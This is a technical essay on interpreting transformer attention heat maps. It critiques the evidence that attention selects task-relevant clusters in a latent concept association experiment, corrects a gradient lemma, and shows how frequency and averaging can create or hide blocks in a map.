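# Reading attention heat maps as evidence that a transformer selects task-relevant clusters

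## What an attention heat map shows and what it is taken to prove

An attention heat map is a grid of coloured cells, each showing how much weight a transformer puts on one piece of its input while it processes another. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. Attention is the step that carries information from one place in a text to another. When the bright cells form square blocks that match groups of tokens the researcher already knows about, researchers usually interpret this to mean that the network has learned to pick out the relevant tokens.

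The hope behind that reading dates back to the paper that introduced the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" and included examples of attention patterns in an appendix.

### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. MIT's *Transformers* (2024) gives the example of "talked", which may be split into "talk" and "ed". In a synthetic experiment, a token can be any symbol, such as a number from 0 to 255. The network has a learned vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and from the first layer on it works only with these vectors.

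An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors. The query represents the token as the one the head is currently processing. The key is what the head compares with other tokens' queries. The value vector is what the token passes on when another token attends to it. For a query at position *i* and a key at position *j*, the head computes

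$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that long vectors produce very large scores, on which training makes little progress. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns the scores of one query into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights. The head's output $o_i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

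Papers use different names for attention scores and attention weights. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "unnormalized" from "normalized" attention scores, and its normalized score is the attention weight. A map labeled only "attention score" can therefore show either quantity, and the two can look quite different.

### One query over four tokens

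This example uses small, invented numbers. The context has four tokens, "wolf", "bus", "van" and "fox", and the last one, "fox", is the query. Query and key vectors have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and value vectors have two entries. The query vector of "fox" is (2, 1, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
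| wolf | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.534 | (1, 0) | (0.53, 0) |
| bus | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.072 | (5, 0) | (0.36, 0) |
| van | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.20) |
| fox | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 | (1, 0) | (0.20, 0) |
| Sum | | | | 13.83 | 1 | | (1.09, 0.20) |

For "wolf", the dot product of the query and key is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4, which is halved to give a score of 2. The weight is 7.39 / 13.83, or 0.534. The bottom right cell holds the head's output for "fox".

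A score depends only on a pair of tokens, whereas a weight also depends on the rest of the context. If "bus" is deleted, the weight on "wolf" rises to 0.576, although its score is still 2. The weight also doesn't determine how much a token contributes to the output. "Bus" gets less than a seventh of the weight of "wolf", yet it adds 0.36 to the first entry of the output, compared with 0.53 from "wolf", because its value vector is five times as long. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) divides the head into the attention pattern, which "can be plotted and read directly", and the content that the head moves, which is opaque. A heat map shows only the attention pattern.

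Real models run many heads in parallel and stack them in layers. The 2017 transformer had eight heads per attention step and six layers in each half of the network, and every head had its own matrices and hence its own attention weights. Within a layer, the network sums the head outputs and adds the total to each token's existing vector. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "wolf" therefore also contains information from other tokens. The map still labels it "wolf", which is accurate about the position but only roughly accurate about the content. The model of Jiang and colleagues has one layer and one head, so it avoids this problem.

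### Two kinds of heat map

An attention heat map shows the weights between token positions in one text. The four weights of "fox" form one row, shaded from pale to dark, with one dark cell, one nearly blank and two in between. The other three tokens supply the other rows. In many language models, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight is zero and the cells above the diagonal stay empty.

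The axes need checking every time because papers use different conventions. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) defines the attention pattern as a matrix in which each row sums to one. Jiang and colleagues apply the softmax down the columns, so in their formulas each column holds one query's weights. A reader who confuses the two conventions will mistake the tokens that receive attention for the tokens that give it.

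*Opening the Black Box* (2023), a study of pretrained language models on non-language tasks, includes typical attention maps over token positions. The inputs contain subsequences with operators such as MAX, and in the sixth layer the tokens inside each subsequence attend to one another and to their operator, forming visible blocks. But the tokens in a subsequence are also adjacent, so a head that favours nearby tokens, whatever they are, would produce much the same map.

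The other kind of map has token types on its axes, and researchers make it by averaging over many texts. The cell for "fox" as query and "wolf" as key holds the mean weight over every text that contains both. If the four-token context is one text and the same context without "bus" is another, the cell holds the mean of 0.534 and 0.576, which is 0.555. Jiang and colleagues use a vocabulary of 256 tokens for their main map of this kind, which gives it 65,536 cells. Their model has no information about positions, so the *score* for two token types is the same in every text, and one could plot a grid of scores directly from the trained matrices, but the weights still vary from context to context.

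Claims about clusters usually rest on maps over token types, since a cluster is a group of types and one text contains only a few of them. A ratio of two averages can summarize the blocks in such a map without a picture. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023) sorted words into topics with a statistical method, then compared the average attention weight between different words of the same topic with the average between words of different topics. The same-topic average was consistently larger in a set of pretrained models.

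When the axes of a heat map are token positions, their order comes from the text. Token types have no natural order, so the researcher has to choose one, and blocks appear only if the members of a group are adjacent on the axis. This choice is harmless when the groups come from the design of the data, but less so when the researcher sorts the axis after looking at the weights, because sorting can produce block-like patterns from noise.

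### What "selection" and "task-relevant" mean

Selection is the claim that a model gives more weight to some tokens because of what they are, and uses the difference in weight to produce its answer. A heat map gives direct evidence only about the weighting. A head can weight tokens very unevenly even if the difference doesn't affect the network's later steps, or if they would reach the same answer without it.

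Some papers use "selection" to mean only that tokens get unequal scores. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) calls the comparison between tokens and a special classification vector the "selection stage" of attention. In a two-layer transformer trained on film and business reviews, more frequent tokens got higher scores at that stage. Whether they scored higher because of their frequency or their meaning is a separate question.

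A task-relevant cluster is a group of tokens that carry information about the correct answer, as determined by how the data are generated. In latent concept association, the synthetic task of Jiang and colleagues, the data-generating rule determines which tokens are clues to the answer and which are noise. No such rule is available for ordinary text. Animal names clearly form a group, for example, but they are of little use for predicting whether a sentence is in the past tense.

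### Four claims in one conclusion

Jiang and colleagues write that their maps "clearly show" that self-attention selects tokens in the same clusters, and that this suggests attention can filter out noise. The hedge in the second half is fair. Still, the step from picture to function takes one sentence, and it contains four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The map has blocks.
2. Training produced the blocks, and neither chance nor the frequencies in the data would have done so alone.
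3. The blocks follow the groups that matter for the task, and not just any groups that exist.
4. The model's answer depends on the blocks.

Comparing the average attention weight within groups to the average between groups shows whether a map has blocks, provided the groups and the order of the axis were fixed in advance. The colours are a poor substitute for this comparison, because a plotting program can show a difference of one per cent as white against black.

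To attribute the blocks to training, a researcher needs to compare the map with maps from the same network before training and from several runs with different random starting points. Frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation. Suppose a head has flat attention, meaning it gives every token in the context the same weight, and animals mostly occur in texts with other animals. A map that adds up the weight each type receives over all texts will then have an animal block, even though the head treats all tokens alike. Token types can also attract weight for reasons unrelated to any grouping. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) averaged the attention of BERT, an early language model, over 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia and found that often more than half of a head's attention went to special marker tokens, full stops and commas. (A token that draws a large weight whatever its content is called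 an attention sink.) So the evidence has to include a comparison that keeps the frequencies the same but removes the head's preference.

Showing that clusters reflect relevance to the task requires data in which tokens can be grouped in two independent ways, only one of which matters for the answer. For example, every token might have a colour and a shape, with only the shape bearing on the answer. Blocks by shape would then support the claim, and blocks by colour would count against it. A stronger test would train a second model on the same tokens, with colour as the informative property, and check whether the blocks change. Without such a contrast, a block is equally consistent with relevance and co-occurrence, since tokens that are clues to the same answer also tend to appear in the same contexts. Training does not guarantee that a model selects only relevant tokens. In the theory of *Attention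 with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, the classification vector may select irrelevant ones unless additional conditions hold.

An attention map, however carefully made, cannot establish that the answer depends on the blocks. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the debate over this in papers from 2019 and 2020. They conclude that pictures of attention are good for generating hypotheses, but that a claim about what drives the model's behaviour needs an intervention to support it. They distinguish plausibility, or whether an explanation fits human intuition, from faithfulness, or whether it describes what the model really does. Attention weight on the expected tokens makes an explanation plausible without showing that it is faithful.

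The intervention has to change the attention weights and leave the rest of the network alone. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes changing the routing (where attention goes) from changing the payload (the value vector at the attended token). Changing the payload while holding the weights fixed tests whether the content matters. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the routing, in models that answer questions about images. The experiment kept the total weight on the image constant and changed only how it was distributed across the image, using an equally concentrated pattern at random locations as a control. The answers changed, so the distribution of attention mattered. But even what the paper calls oracle attention recovered only 49–60% of the examples at stake, so a good part of the effect came from elsewhere.

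In practice, an attention pattern can fit the task without the model's answer depending on it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string: checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and checking that the brackets nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. Li and colleagues then tested them on strings with equal counts but broken nesting, where the rules disagree. Some attention heads distinguished positions where the nesting had broken from those where it had not, and models with such heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule. The maps alone would suggest that these heads carry out the rule.

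Li and colleagues then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models whose heads had consistently favoured the positions with broken nesting got worse at the nesting rule, as expected, but models whose heads had switched their preference depending on how the string ended got better at it. In the second group, the attention pattern had tracked the rule while interfering with the models' ability to apply it. On strings like those in training, flattening the attention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so an experimenter who tested only those strings would have missed both effects.

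## An experiment with known clusters: latent concept association

Jiang and colleagues designed latent concept association after observing a weakness of language models that they call context hijacking. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but it answers "Chicago" if the prompt first states, correctly, that the tower is not in Chicago. The researchers suspected that such models retrieve facts by association, using the words in the context as clues regardless of what the sentence means. In their task, a very simple version of this retrieval, the context is a collection of clues in no particular order, and the model has to predict the token they indicate.

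### How the task generates a context

Each token stands for a string of $m$ bits, and each bit represents a hidden concept. For "Paris", Jiang and colleagues suggest the concepts of being a capital and being French. Every possible string has its own token, so there are $2^m$ tokens, and a token's number is its string read in binary. With $m = 3$, the string 101 is token 5. The model receives each token's identity but not its bits, so it has to learn from the data which tokens are similar. Two tokens are similar if their strings have a small Hamming distance $D_H$, the number of bits in which they differ.

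To make one training example, the program does three things:

1. It picks an answer $z^*$, with all tokens equally likely.
2. It draws all but the last of the $L$ context tokens, independently of one another, from the mixture
$$p(z \mid z^*) = \omega\, \pi(z \mid z^*) + (1-\omega)\,\frac{1}{2^m}$$
3. It draws the last token from $\pi$ alone.

The informative distribution $\pi$ gives a token $z$ a probability proportional to $e^{-D_H(z, z^*)/\beta}$ if it belongs to $\mathcal{N}(z^*)$, the set of tokens that can serve as clues to the answer $z^*$, and zero otherwise. In the basic task, this set contains every token except the answer. A small $\beta$ concentrates the clues close to the answer. The weight $\omega$ sets how much of the context is signal. At $\omega = 1$ every token comes from $\pi$, and at $\omega = 0.5$ about half are uniform noise.

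The last token gets special treatment because it supplies the query. If it could be noise, the head would sometimes have to pick out the clues using a query unrelated to the answer.

Take $m = 3$, $\beta = 1$, $\omega = 0.5$ and the answer 101. The probabilities below are for each single token.

| Tokens | Distance from 101 | e to the minus distance | Informative part π | Mixture p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
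| 001, 100, 111 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.236 | 0.180 |
| 000, 011, 110 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| 010 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.078 |
| 101 | 0 | not allowed | 0 | 0.063 |

The answer can still appear in the context, but only as noise, and it is the rarest token there, so copying the most common token would be a poor strategy. A single clue isn't enough to identify the answer either, since 100 is one bit away from 000 and 110 as well as from 101. But 101 is the only string one bit away from all of 001, 100 and 111, so a model that uses all three can work out the answer.

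### The model

The formula for this one-layer, one-head transformer leaves out normalization and the residual connection, the step that adds a head's output to the token's existing vector. For each candidate answer $y$, the model computes a number called a logit, and the largest logit wins:

$$f_y = W_E(y)^T\, W_V \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l\, W_E(t_l)$$

Here $W_E(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$, $a_l$ is the attention weight from the last token to position $l$, and $W_V$ is the value matrix, which turns embeddings into value vectors. The model uses the same embeddings to read the context and to compare the result with the candidate answers.

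Without a residual connection, information from the context can reach the answer only through the attention weights. Even the last token contributes its own content only to the extent that it attends to itself. This makes the model an unusually favourable case for interpreting heat maps, because information in a standard transformer can bypass any given head.

### Flat attention solves the basic task

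Jiang and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that this model can solve the basic task without selecting anything. The theorem assumes at least three bits, no noise ($\omega = 1$) and the full set of possible clues. Under these assumptions, for any error rate above zero, some setting of the model has a lower error rate if the context is long enough.

Their construction sets $W_K$ and $W_Q$, the matrices that produce keys and queries, to zero. All scores are then zero and every weight is $1/L$. The embeddings have length one and stand at right angles to one another, so their average is simply a tally of how often each token occurs. The value matrix turns the tally into an answer. In their equation 5.1 it is

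$$W_V = \sum_{t} W_E(t) \sum_{t' \in \mathcal{N}_1(t)} W_E(t')^T$$

where $\mathcal{N}_1(t)$ contains the possible clues to $t$ that are exactly one bit away. Each token in the context adds its attention weight to the logits of its one-bit neighbours. A candidate's logit is therefore the share of the context that its neighbours make up. In the three-bit example without noise, the neighbours of 101 make up 70.8% of the context on average. The runners-up are 000, 011 and 110, at 50.4% each. With enough tokens the actual shares come close to these averages, and 101 wins.

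The proof gives an explicit context length that is sufficient, but for $m = 8$ and $\beta = 1$ it is about 24 million tokens, while the default in the experiments is 256. The proof also contains a small error. Its last step drops the constant that makes $\pi$ sum to one, so for $\beta = 1$ it gives the right answer a lead of at least 0.233, but the lead in the three-bit example is only 0.204. The theorem still holds, since any positive lead is enough in a long enough context.

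An existence proof doesn't show what training finds, so Jiang and colleagues tested this for the value matrix. They replaced the value matrix in trained models with the one from equation 5.1 and measured the accuracy again. As a baseline, they used matrices built in the same way but with randomly chosen tokens in place of the neighbours. Accuracy stayed much higher with the constructed matrix than with the random ones. When they compared low-rank versions of the matrices, the constructed matrix was also closer to the trained one than either the random constructions or a freshly initialised matrix.

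In a further experiment they froze the value matrix at the identity, which passes embeddings through unchanged, and accuracy fell, especially in short contexts. Their Lemma 2 shows one way this can happen. If a short context consists of one repeated token, the identity matrix makes the model answer with that token, but in the noiseless task the answer is never a token from the context.

The model in Theorem 1 solves its task, but a heat map of its attention would be one uniform colour. The task needs to include tokens that are better ignored for attention to have something to select.

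### Splitting the tokens into clusters

The clustered version changes only the set of possible clues. It now contains the tokens whose first bit matches the answer's:

$$\mathcal{N}(z^*) = \{z : z_1 = z_1^*\} \setminus \{z^*\}$$

This splits the vocabulary into two halves. For the answer 101, the clues are 100, 111 and 110. At $\omega = 0.5$, the mixture gives 100 and 111 a probability of 0.274 each, 110 a probability of 0.140, and the other five tokens 0.0625 each. Token 001, which was among the best clues in the basic task, now appears only as noise.

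The last token, which is the query, always comes from the informative part, so its first bit matches the answer's and identifies the relevant half of the vocabulary. Every possible answer in that half is equally likely to produce any given token from the other half. Those tokens therefore don't help distinguish between the answers, and a model could give them zero weight without losing information. Few experiments on attention define the task-relevant cluster this clearly.

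Ignoring the other half has limited benefit, however. At $\omega = 0.5$, half the context is noise, and half of that noise falls in the right cluster by chance. A head that filtered perfectly by cluster would therefore raise the informative share of the tokens it attends to from one half to two thirds. It may not need to filter at all, since a suitable value matrix might let flat attention solve this task too.

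Jiang and colleagues also trained models on a version in which the clues must match the answer in the first two bits. This makes four clusters, and perfect filtering would raise the informative share to four fifths. With three bits, this version would be trivial because each cluster would have two members and the last token would always be the answer's partner. With eight bits, each cluster has 64 members.

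### The attention maps

The main heat map comes from the one-bit version with $m = 8$, which gives two clusters of 128 tokens. It is an average, according to its caption, but the caption doesn't specify over what. The appendix has maps for both versions of the clustered task, averaged over 10 runs. In the conference edition, these cover five to eight bits.

The appendix lists defaults that hold "unless otherwise stated": $\omega = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$, a context of 256 tokens, embeddings with 256 entries and the full set of clues. The clustered experiments replace the full set of clues. Their description includes no other changes, so the remaining defaults presumably apply. All parts of the model, including the embeddings, train together in these experiments.

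Jiang and colleagues conclude from these maps that attention selects same-cluster tokens, and they report that the pattern in the two-bit version is "as expected".

Two features of the design support the claim. First, the data-generating rule fixes the clusters in advance. If the axes list the tokens in numerical order and the first bit is the leading digit, the clusters are tokens 0 to 127 and 128 to 255, and any blocks appear without sorting. Second, the two-bit version changes which tokens matter while keeping the same vocabulary and architecture, and the pattern reportedly changes too. The blocks are therefore unlikely to be an accident of how the tokens are numbered. But the two-bit rule also changes which tokens occur together, and differences in frequency can affect an averaged map on their own.

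The evidence for the attention claim is otherwise much weaker than the evidence for the value matrix. Jiang and colleagues don't quantify the contrast between the blocks and the rest of the map, so the average weight inside a cluster could be ten times the average outside it or only slightly higher. They show no map of an untrained model. They report no accuracy for the models trained on clustered data, so it is unclear how well these models solve the task. They also didn't flatten or replace the attention weights to see whether the answers change, although they ran this kind of test on the value matrix, with random matrices for comparison.

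Their results on embeddings suggest a more specific doubt. In models trained with fewer embedding entries than tokens, they found that the similarity (dot product) of two embeddings falls roughly linearly as the Hamming distance grows. Their Theorem 3 derives this relation for the basic task when the value matrix is the identity and the loss is at its minimum. Theorem 4 shows that, under some conditions on the slope and the context length, flat attention can still solve the basic task with embeddings of nearly this form.

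If the clustered models learn similar embeddings, the map could have blocks even if a head favours similar tokens in general and gives the first bit no special role. At $m = 8$, two tokens differ in 3.5 bits on average if they share a first bit and in 4.5 if they don't. Sorting the same map by the second bit would help to distinguish this general preference from the cluster rule alone, because only the general preference would produce blocks again.

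### The gradient argument

Jiang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the blocks. Training adjusts a model step by step to reduce the loss $\ell$, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The gradient of the loss with respect to an attention score shows how strongly, and in which direction, a step would tend to move that score. Their Lemma 6 gives this gradient for token $t$ as the key and the last token as the query:

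$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_t} = \nabla \ell^{\,T}\, W_E^T W_V \Big(\alpha_t\, p_t\, W_E(t) - p_t \sum_{l=1}^{L} p_{t_l} W_E(t_l)\Big)$$

Here $u_t$ is the score, $p_t$ is the attention weight on one occurrence of $t$, and $\alpha_t$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in the context. According to the paper, tokens from the same cluster tend to occur together, so $\alpha_t$ is typically larger for them, and the gradient usually contributes more to their scores.

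The formula is correct only if $t$ occurs exactly once. The proof differentiates the softmax as though changing $u_t$ affected a single position. But all copies of a token share one score in this model, and raising it increases the weight of every copy at once. The softmax divides by a sum that contains all these copies. The correct derivative for the weight at position $l$ is therefore

$$\frac{\partial p_{t_l}}{\partial u_t} = p_{t_l}\big(\mathbf{1}[t_l = t] - \alpha_t\, p_t\big)$$

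where the bracketed indicator is 1 if position $l$ holds $t$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the embeddings and adding up the positions gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_t} = \alpha_t\, p_t\, \nabla \ell^{\,T}\, W_E^T W_V \big(W_E(t) - h\big), \qquad h = \sum_{l=1}^{L} p_{t_l} W_E(t_l)$$

so the count belongs on both terms.

Suppose a context has three tokens, A, A and B, with equal scores, so each position has a weight of 1/3. If the score of A rises slightly, the published formula implies that the total weight on A grows at a rate of 4/9 while the weight on B shrinks at a rate of 1/9, which is impossible because the weights must sum to one. The corrected formula gives rates of 2/9 and −2/9. The published formula also generally gives a nonzero gradient for a token that isn't in the context, even though that token's score can't affect the output.

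These experiments draw 256 context tokens from a vocabulary of 256, so tokens normally repeat. With the default settings, seven tokens in the right cluster are one bit away from the answer, and each occurs more than six times on average.

The argument about frequency still holds after the correction, and it becomes simpler because $\alpha_t$ now multiplies the whole expression. However, the count affects only the size of the gradient. The gradient's sign depends on the rest of the formula, which compares the value vector of $t$ with the average of all the value vectors the head attends to.

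Other papers derive the same rule for attention in general. In *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), the gradient for one score is the attention weight multiplied by the difference between that position's term and the attention-weighted average. Summing this over all copies of a token gives the corrected lemma. Training raises a score if the token's value vector would reduce the loss more than the average one does, and lowers it otherwise. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives this rule in a different way and notes that it has the same form as REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that makes better-than-average actions more likely.

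A frequent token with a below-average value vector will therefore lose attention faster than a rare one. Suppose that, in the one-bit version with the default settings, the value matrix already has the form of equation 5.1 while attention is still flat. Only the answer's seven neighbours, which make up about 18% of the context, add anything to the answer's logit. Their value vectors are better than average, so their scores rise. The scores of all other tokens fall, including those of the other 121 tokens in the right cluster.

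A token in the right cluster that is two bits away from the answer occurs about 2.7 times on average, compared with 0.5 times for a token in the wrong cluster. Its score is therefore pushed down more than five times as hard, even though it belongs to the cluster that attention supposedly selects.

Over the whole cluster, the seven neighbours outweigh the rest. The average score rises in the right cluster and falls in the wrong one, so the gradient does point towards blocks in this case. This happens because all the useful tokens are in the right cluster, which is not the reason Jiang and colleagues give. The blocks would also be uneven. Averaged over the many answers compatible with a given query, the gradient raises the scores of same-cluster tokens that differ from the query in up to three bits and lowers the scores of those that differ in four or more, which make up half of the cluster.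 At this stage of training, attention would be moving more towards tokens similar to the query than towards the cluster as a whole.

*Scan and Snap* (2023) analyzes mathematically how one-layer transformers train. In its setting, attention gradually concentrates on tokens that often occur with the query and are also distinct. This excludes tokens that are common everywhere, although a small dataset can make some of them look distinct by accident. Lemma 6, as Jiang and colleagues use it, relies on co-occurrence alone.

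Real training is more complicated than these formulas. The value matrix starts out random, so which tokens have above-average value vectors at first depends largely on chance, and a high count amplifies a push whether its direction is right or wrong. The scores also can't move independently, because they all come from the same key, query and embedding matrices. AdamW, the training algorithm in these experiments, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a gradient that is consistently twice as large doesn't produce a step twice as large.

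## How averaging can create or hide a block

Each of the 65,536 cells in Jiang and colleagues' main map combines many numbers into one. A token can occur several times in a context, researchers feed the model many contexts, and they often repeat the training from new starting points. Larger models also have more heads and layers. Averaging over any of these can create a block that no single attention pattern contains, or hide one that exists.

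### Repeated tokens and the frequency effect

Suppose a context contains token 5 three times and the query gives each copy a weight of 0.004. The map has only one cell for this pair of token types. A researcher could enter the total weight, 0.012, or the weight per occurrence, 0.004. The total depends on both how strongly the head attends to each copy and how many copies the context contains.

In latent concept association, the second influence is strong enough to produce a block without any help from the first. Jiang and colleagues don't give the calculation that follows, which applies their sampling rule to a head with flat attention. With two clusters, an informative token always shares the last token's cluster, and a noise token does so half of the time. Leaving aside the last position itself, the expected share of the context in the last token's cluster is

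$$\omega + \frac{1-\omega}{2} = \frac{1+\omega}{2}$$

At $\omega = 0.5$, this is three quarters. With flat attention, the last token's cluster therefore receives three quarters of the weight and the other cluster one quarter. The clusters are equally large, so a map that adds up the weight for each pair of types shows a 3:1 block, even though the head has no preference at all. For other noise levels, the ratio is

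$$\frac{(1+\omega)/2}{(1-\omega)/2} = \frac{1+\omega}{1-\omega}$$

With $C$ equally large clusters, the contrast becomes $1 + C\omega/(1-\omega)$, which is 5:1 for four clusters at $\omega = 0.5$. If attention stayed flat throughout, moving from the one-bit to the two-bit version of the task would change the summed map from two blocks to four and sharpen the contrast.

The size of this effect depends on what the researcher enters in the cell. For the default settings with eight bits and two clusters, a flat head gives these averages:

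| Content of the cell | Same cluster | Other cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight, with zero for contexts that lack the token | 0.0058 | 0.0019 | 3 |
| Total weight, only over contexts that contain the token | 0.0089 | 0.0050 | 1.8 |
| Weight per occurrence | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 1 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | no block |

Skipping the contexts that lack a token shrinks the block but doesn't remove it. A same-cluster type that occurs at all occurs about 2.3 times on average, compared with 1.3 times for a type from the other cluster. Dividing the total weight by the number of occurrences does remove the block. So does plotting scores, which don't depend on the rest of the context. (The zeros in the table follow the construction in Theorem 1, but any equal scores give flat attention.)

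In the summed map of a flat head, the block would even fade with Hamming distance from the query, because types one bit away occur about 2.2 times per context on average, while types that match the query only in the first bit occur 0.7 times. One would expect the same fading from a head that had learned the hidden bits.

Frequency can also hide a preference. If a head gave each token from the other cluster three times the weight of a same-cluster token, this preference would cancel the 3:1 difference in frequency, and the summed map would be uniform. If a head preferred same-cluster tokens by a factor of two, the map would show a 6:1 block.

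The choice of queries also matters. These figures use only the last token as the query. If the map used all 256 positions, many queries would be noise tokens, and a flat head would produce a summed block with a ratio of $(1+\omega^2)/(1-\omega^2)$, or 5:3 at $\omega = 0.5$.

Jiang and colleagues don't say whether their maps show scores or weights, or how they treated repeated tokens. They write in the appendix that attention selects tokens in the same cluster as the last token, so the queries are probably last tokens. Lemma 6 uses the weight on a single occurrence, so a per-occurrence map would be the natural choice, but this is a guess. This frequency effect did not affect the maps if they show scores or weights per occurrence, but if they show summed weights, a 3:1 contrast in the two-cluster map would not be evidence of selection.

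### Averaging over contexts

Dividing by the number of occurrences fully corrects for flat attention only if all contexts are equally long. A flat head gives each token a weight of 0.1 in a context of ten tokens and 0.01 in a context of a hundred. If members of the same group mostly appear together in short texts, and members of different groups in long ones, the per-occurrence map could show a block with weights nearly ten times those outside it. Multiplying each weight by the length of its context before averaging corrects this. The contexts in latent concept association all have 256 tokens, but natural texts vary in length. Long inputs also dilute attention in models of single cells, which complicates pooled attention there.

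Pairs of types that never occur in the same context cause another problem. The evaluation sets of Jiang and colleagues contain 1,024 contexts each. If a map were built from one such set, each type would be the query in only four contexts on average. About 21% of cells for different-cluster pairs would then be empty, compared with about 7% for same-cluster pairs. A program that fills empty cells with zero would make the blocks of a flat head about 17% brighter than the rest, even in a per-occurrence map. Leaving empty cells blank, or using more contexts, avoids the problem.

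Averaging over contexts loses different information in different models. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, only the competing tokens can change the weight for a pair of types. A deeper model can treat the same pair differently in different contexts. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) examined a network that processes images as grids of patches. It found that some heads in lower layers had much the same pattern for every image, while the patterns of heads in higher layers changed with the content. A mean map therefore describes those lower-layer heads well but blurs the patterns of the higher-layer ones.

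Such a head can also switch between two modes. *VisQA* (2021), a tool for inspecting models that answer questions about images, plots the distribution of how concentrated each head's attention is over about 1,500 image-question pairs. Some heads always spread their attention widely and some always focus on a few items, but others have distributions with two peaks, one for each behaviour. The mean of a two-peaked distribution can fall between the peaks, at a level of concentration that the head rarely shows.

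An attention map averaged over many contexts can mainly reflect position even if each individual map follows content. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, averaged the attention of image models over the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In a model trained with DINOv2, a standard method, the heads' average attention was mostly concentrated at the centre of the image. Photographers tend to put their subject there, so a head that follows the subject would have a similar average to one that always attends to the centre, and only the maps for individual images can distinguish them.

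### Averaging over runs

A mean over runs is the average weight that trained models put on the cluster, but there may not be any single model that puts that much weight there.

Imagine ten runs on data in which half of each context shares the query's cluster, so that a flat head would put 0.5 of its weight there. (In latent concept association at $\omega = 0.5$, the flat value would be 0.75.) Three runs put 0.9 of the weight in the cluster and seven put 0.5:

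$$\frac{3 \times 0.9 + 7 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.62$$

Training produced a strong preference for the cluster in three networks and none in the other seven. The averaged map shows a modest preference of 0.62, but no run has a value near that. Ten runs at exactly 0.62 would give the same map, so a reader who sees only the average would naturally conclude that training produces a modest preference.

The two groups are easy to see in the ten separate values, but an error bar does little to reveal them. The standard error of this mean is 0.06, which is also typical of a weak, somewhat noisy effect.

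Mixtures of this kind occur. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) cites earlier work in which models that differed only in random seed fell into two groups, in both behaviour and mechanism. The small transformers trained on bracket strings also varied from run to run.

Jiang and colleagues averaged their appendix maps over 10 runs and show no measure of spread. They give standard errors for most of their other results, such as accuracy and the geometry of the embeddings, and they plot the spectra of the embedding matrix separately for four runs. Plotting attention maps for individual runs would have shown whether the averages combine runs with different patterns.

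When a model has several heads, averaging across runs also requires choosing which heads to average. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their numbering is arbitrary, and swapping two heads along with all their matrices doesn't change the function the network computes. Head 3 in one run therefore has no special connection to head 3 in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a family of language models available in several random seeds. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps in every model, but their location varied considerably between seeds. Averaging "head 3 of layer 2" across runs would mix such a head with unrelated ones and could hide a pattern that every run had learned.

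One remedy is to match the heads before comparing them. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) trained language models repeatedly from scratch, gave them the same prompts and compared each head with the most similar heads in the other models. But the best match among many candidates will look somewhat similar even by chance, so matching needs its own baseline. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) instead ran the same analysis, without matching heads, on nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model at 154 points in training each, to see whether heads that help with ambiguous words appear at similar times and places.

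The model of Jiang and colleagues has only one head, so there are no heads to match across runs. Corresponding cells in two runs refer to the same pair of types, so averaging over runs is legitimate, but the average can still mix runs with different attention patterns.

### Mean weights and mean scores

Averaging the scores and then applying the softmax gives a different map from averaging the weights, because the softmax is not linear. If one run has a score far above the others, it can affect the first map far more than the second.

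Take a context with one token from the query's cluster and one from the other cluster. In nine runs out of ten, the two have equal scores. In the tenth, the same-cluster token leads by 20 points, so its weight is practically 1. The mean weight on this token is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$$

The mean lead is 2 points, and the softmax turns this into

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 1} = 0.88$$

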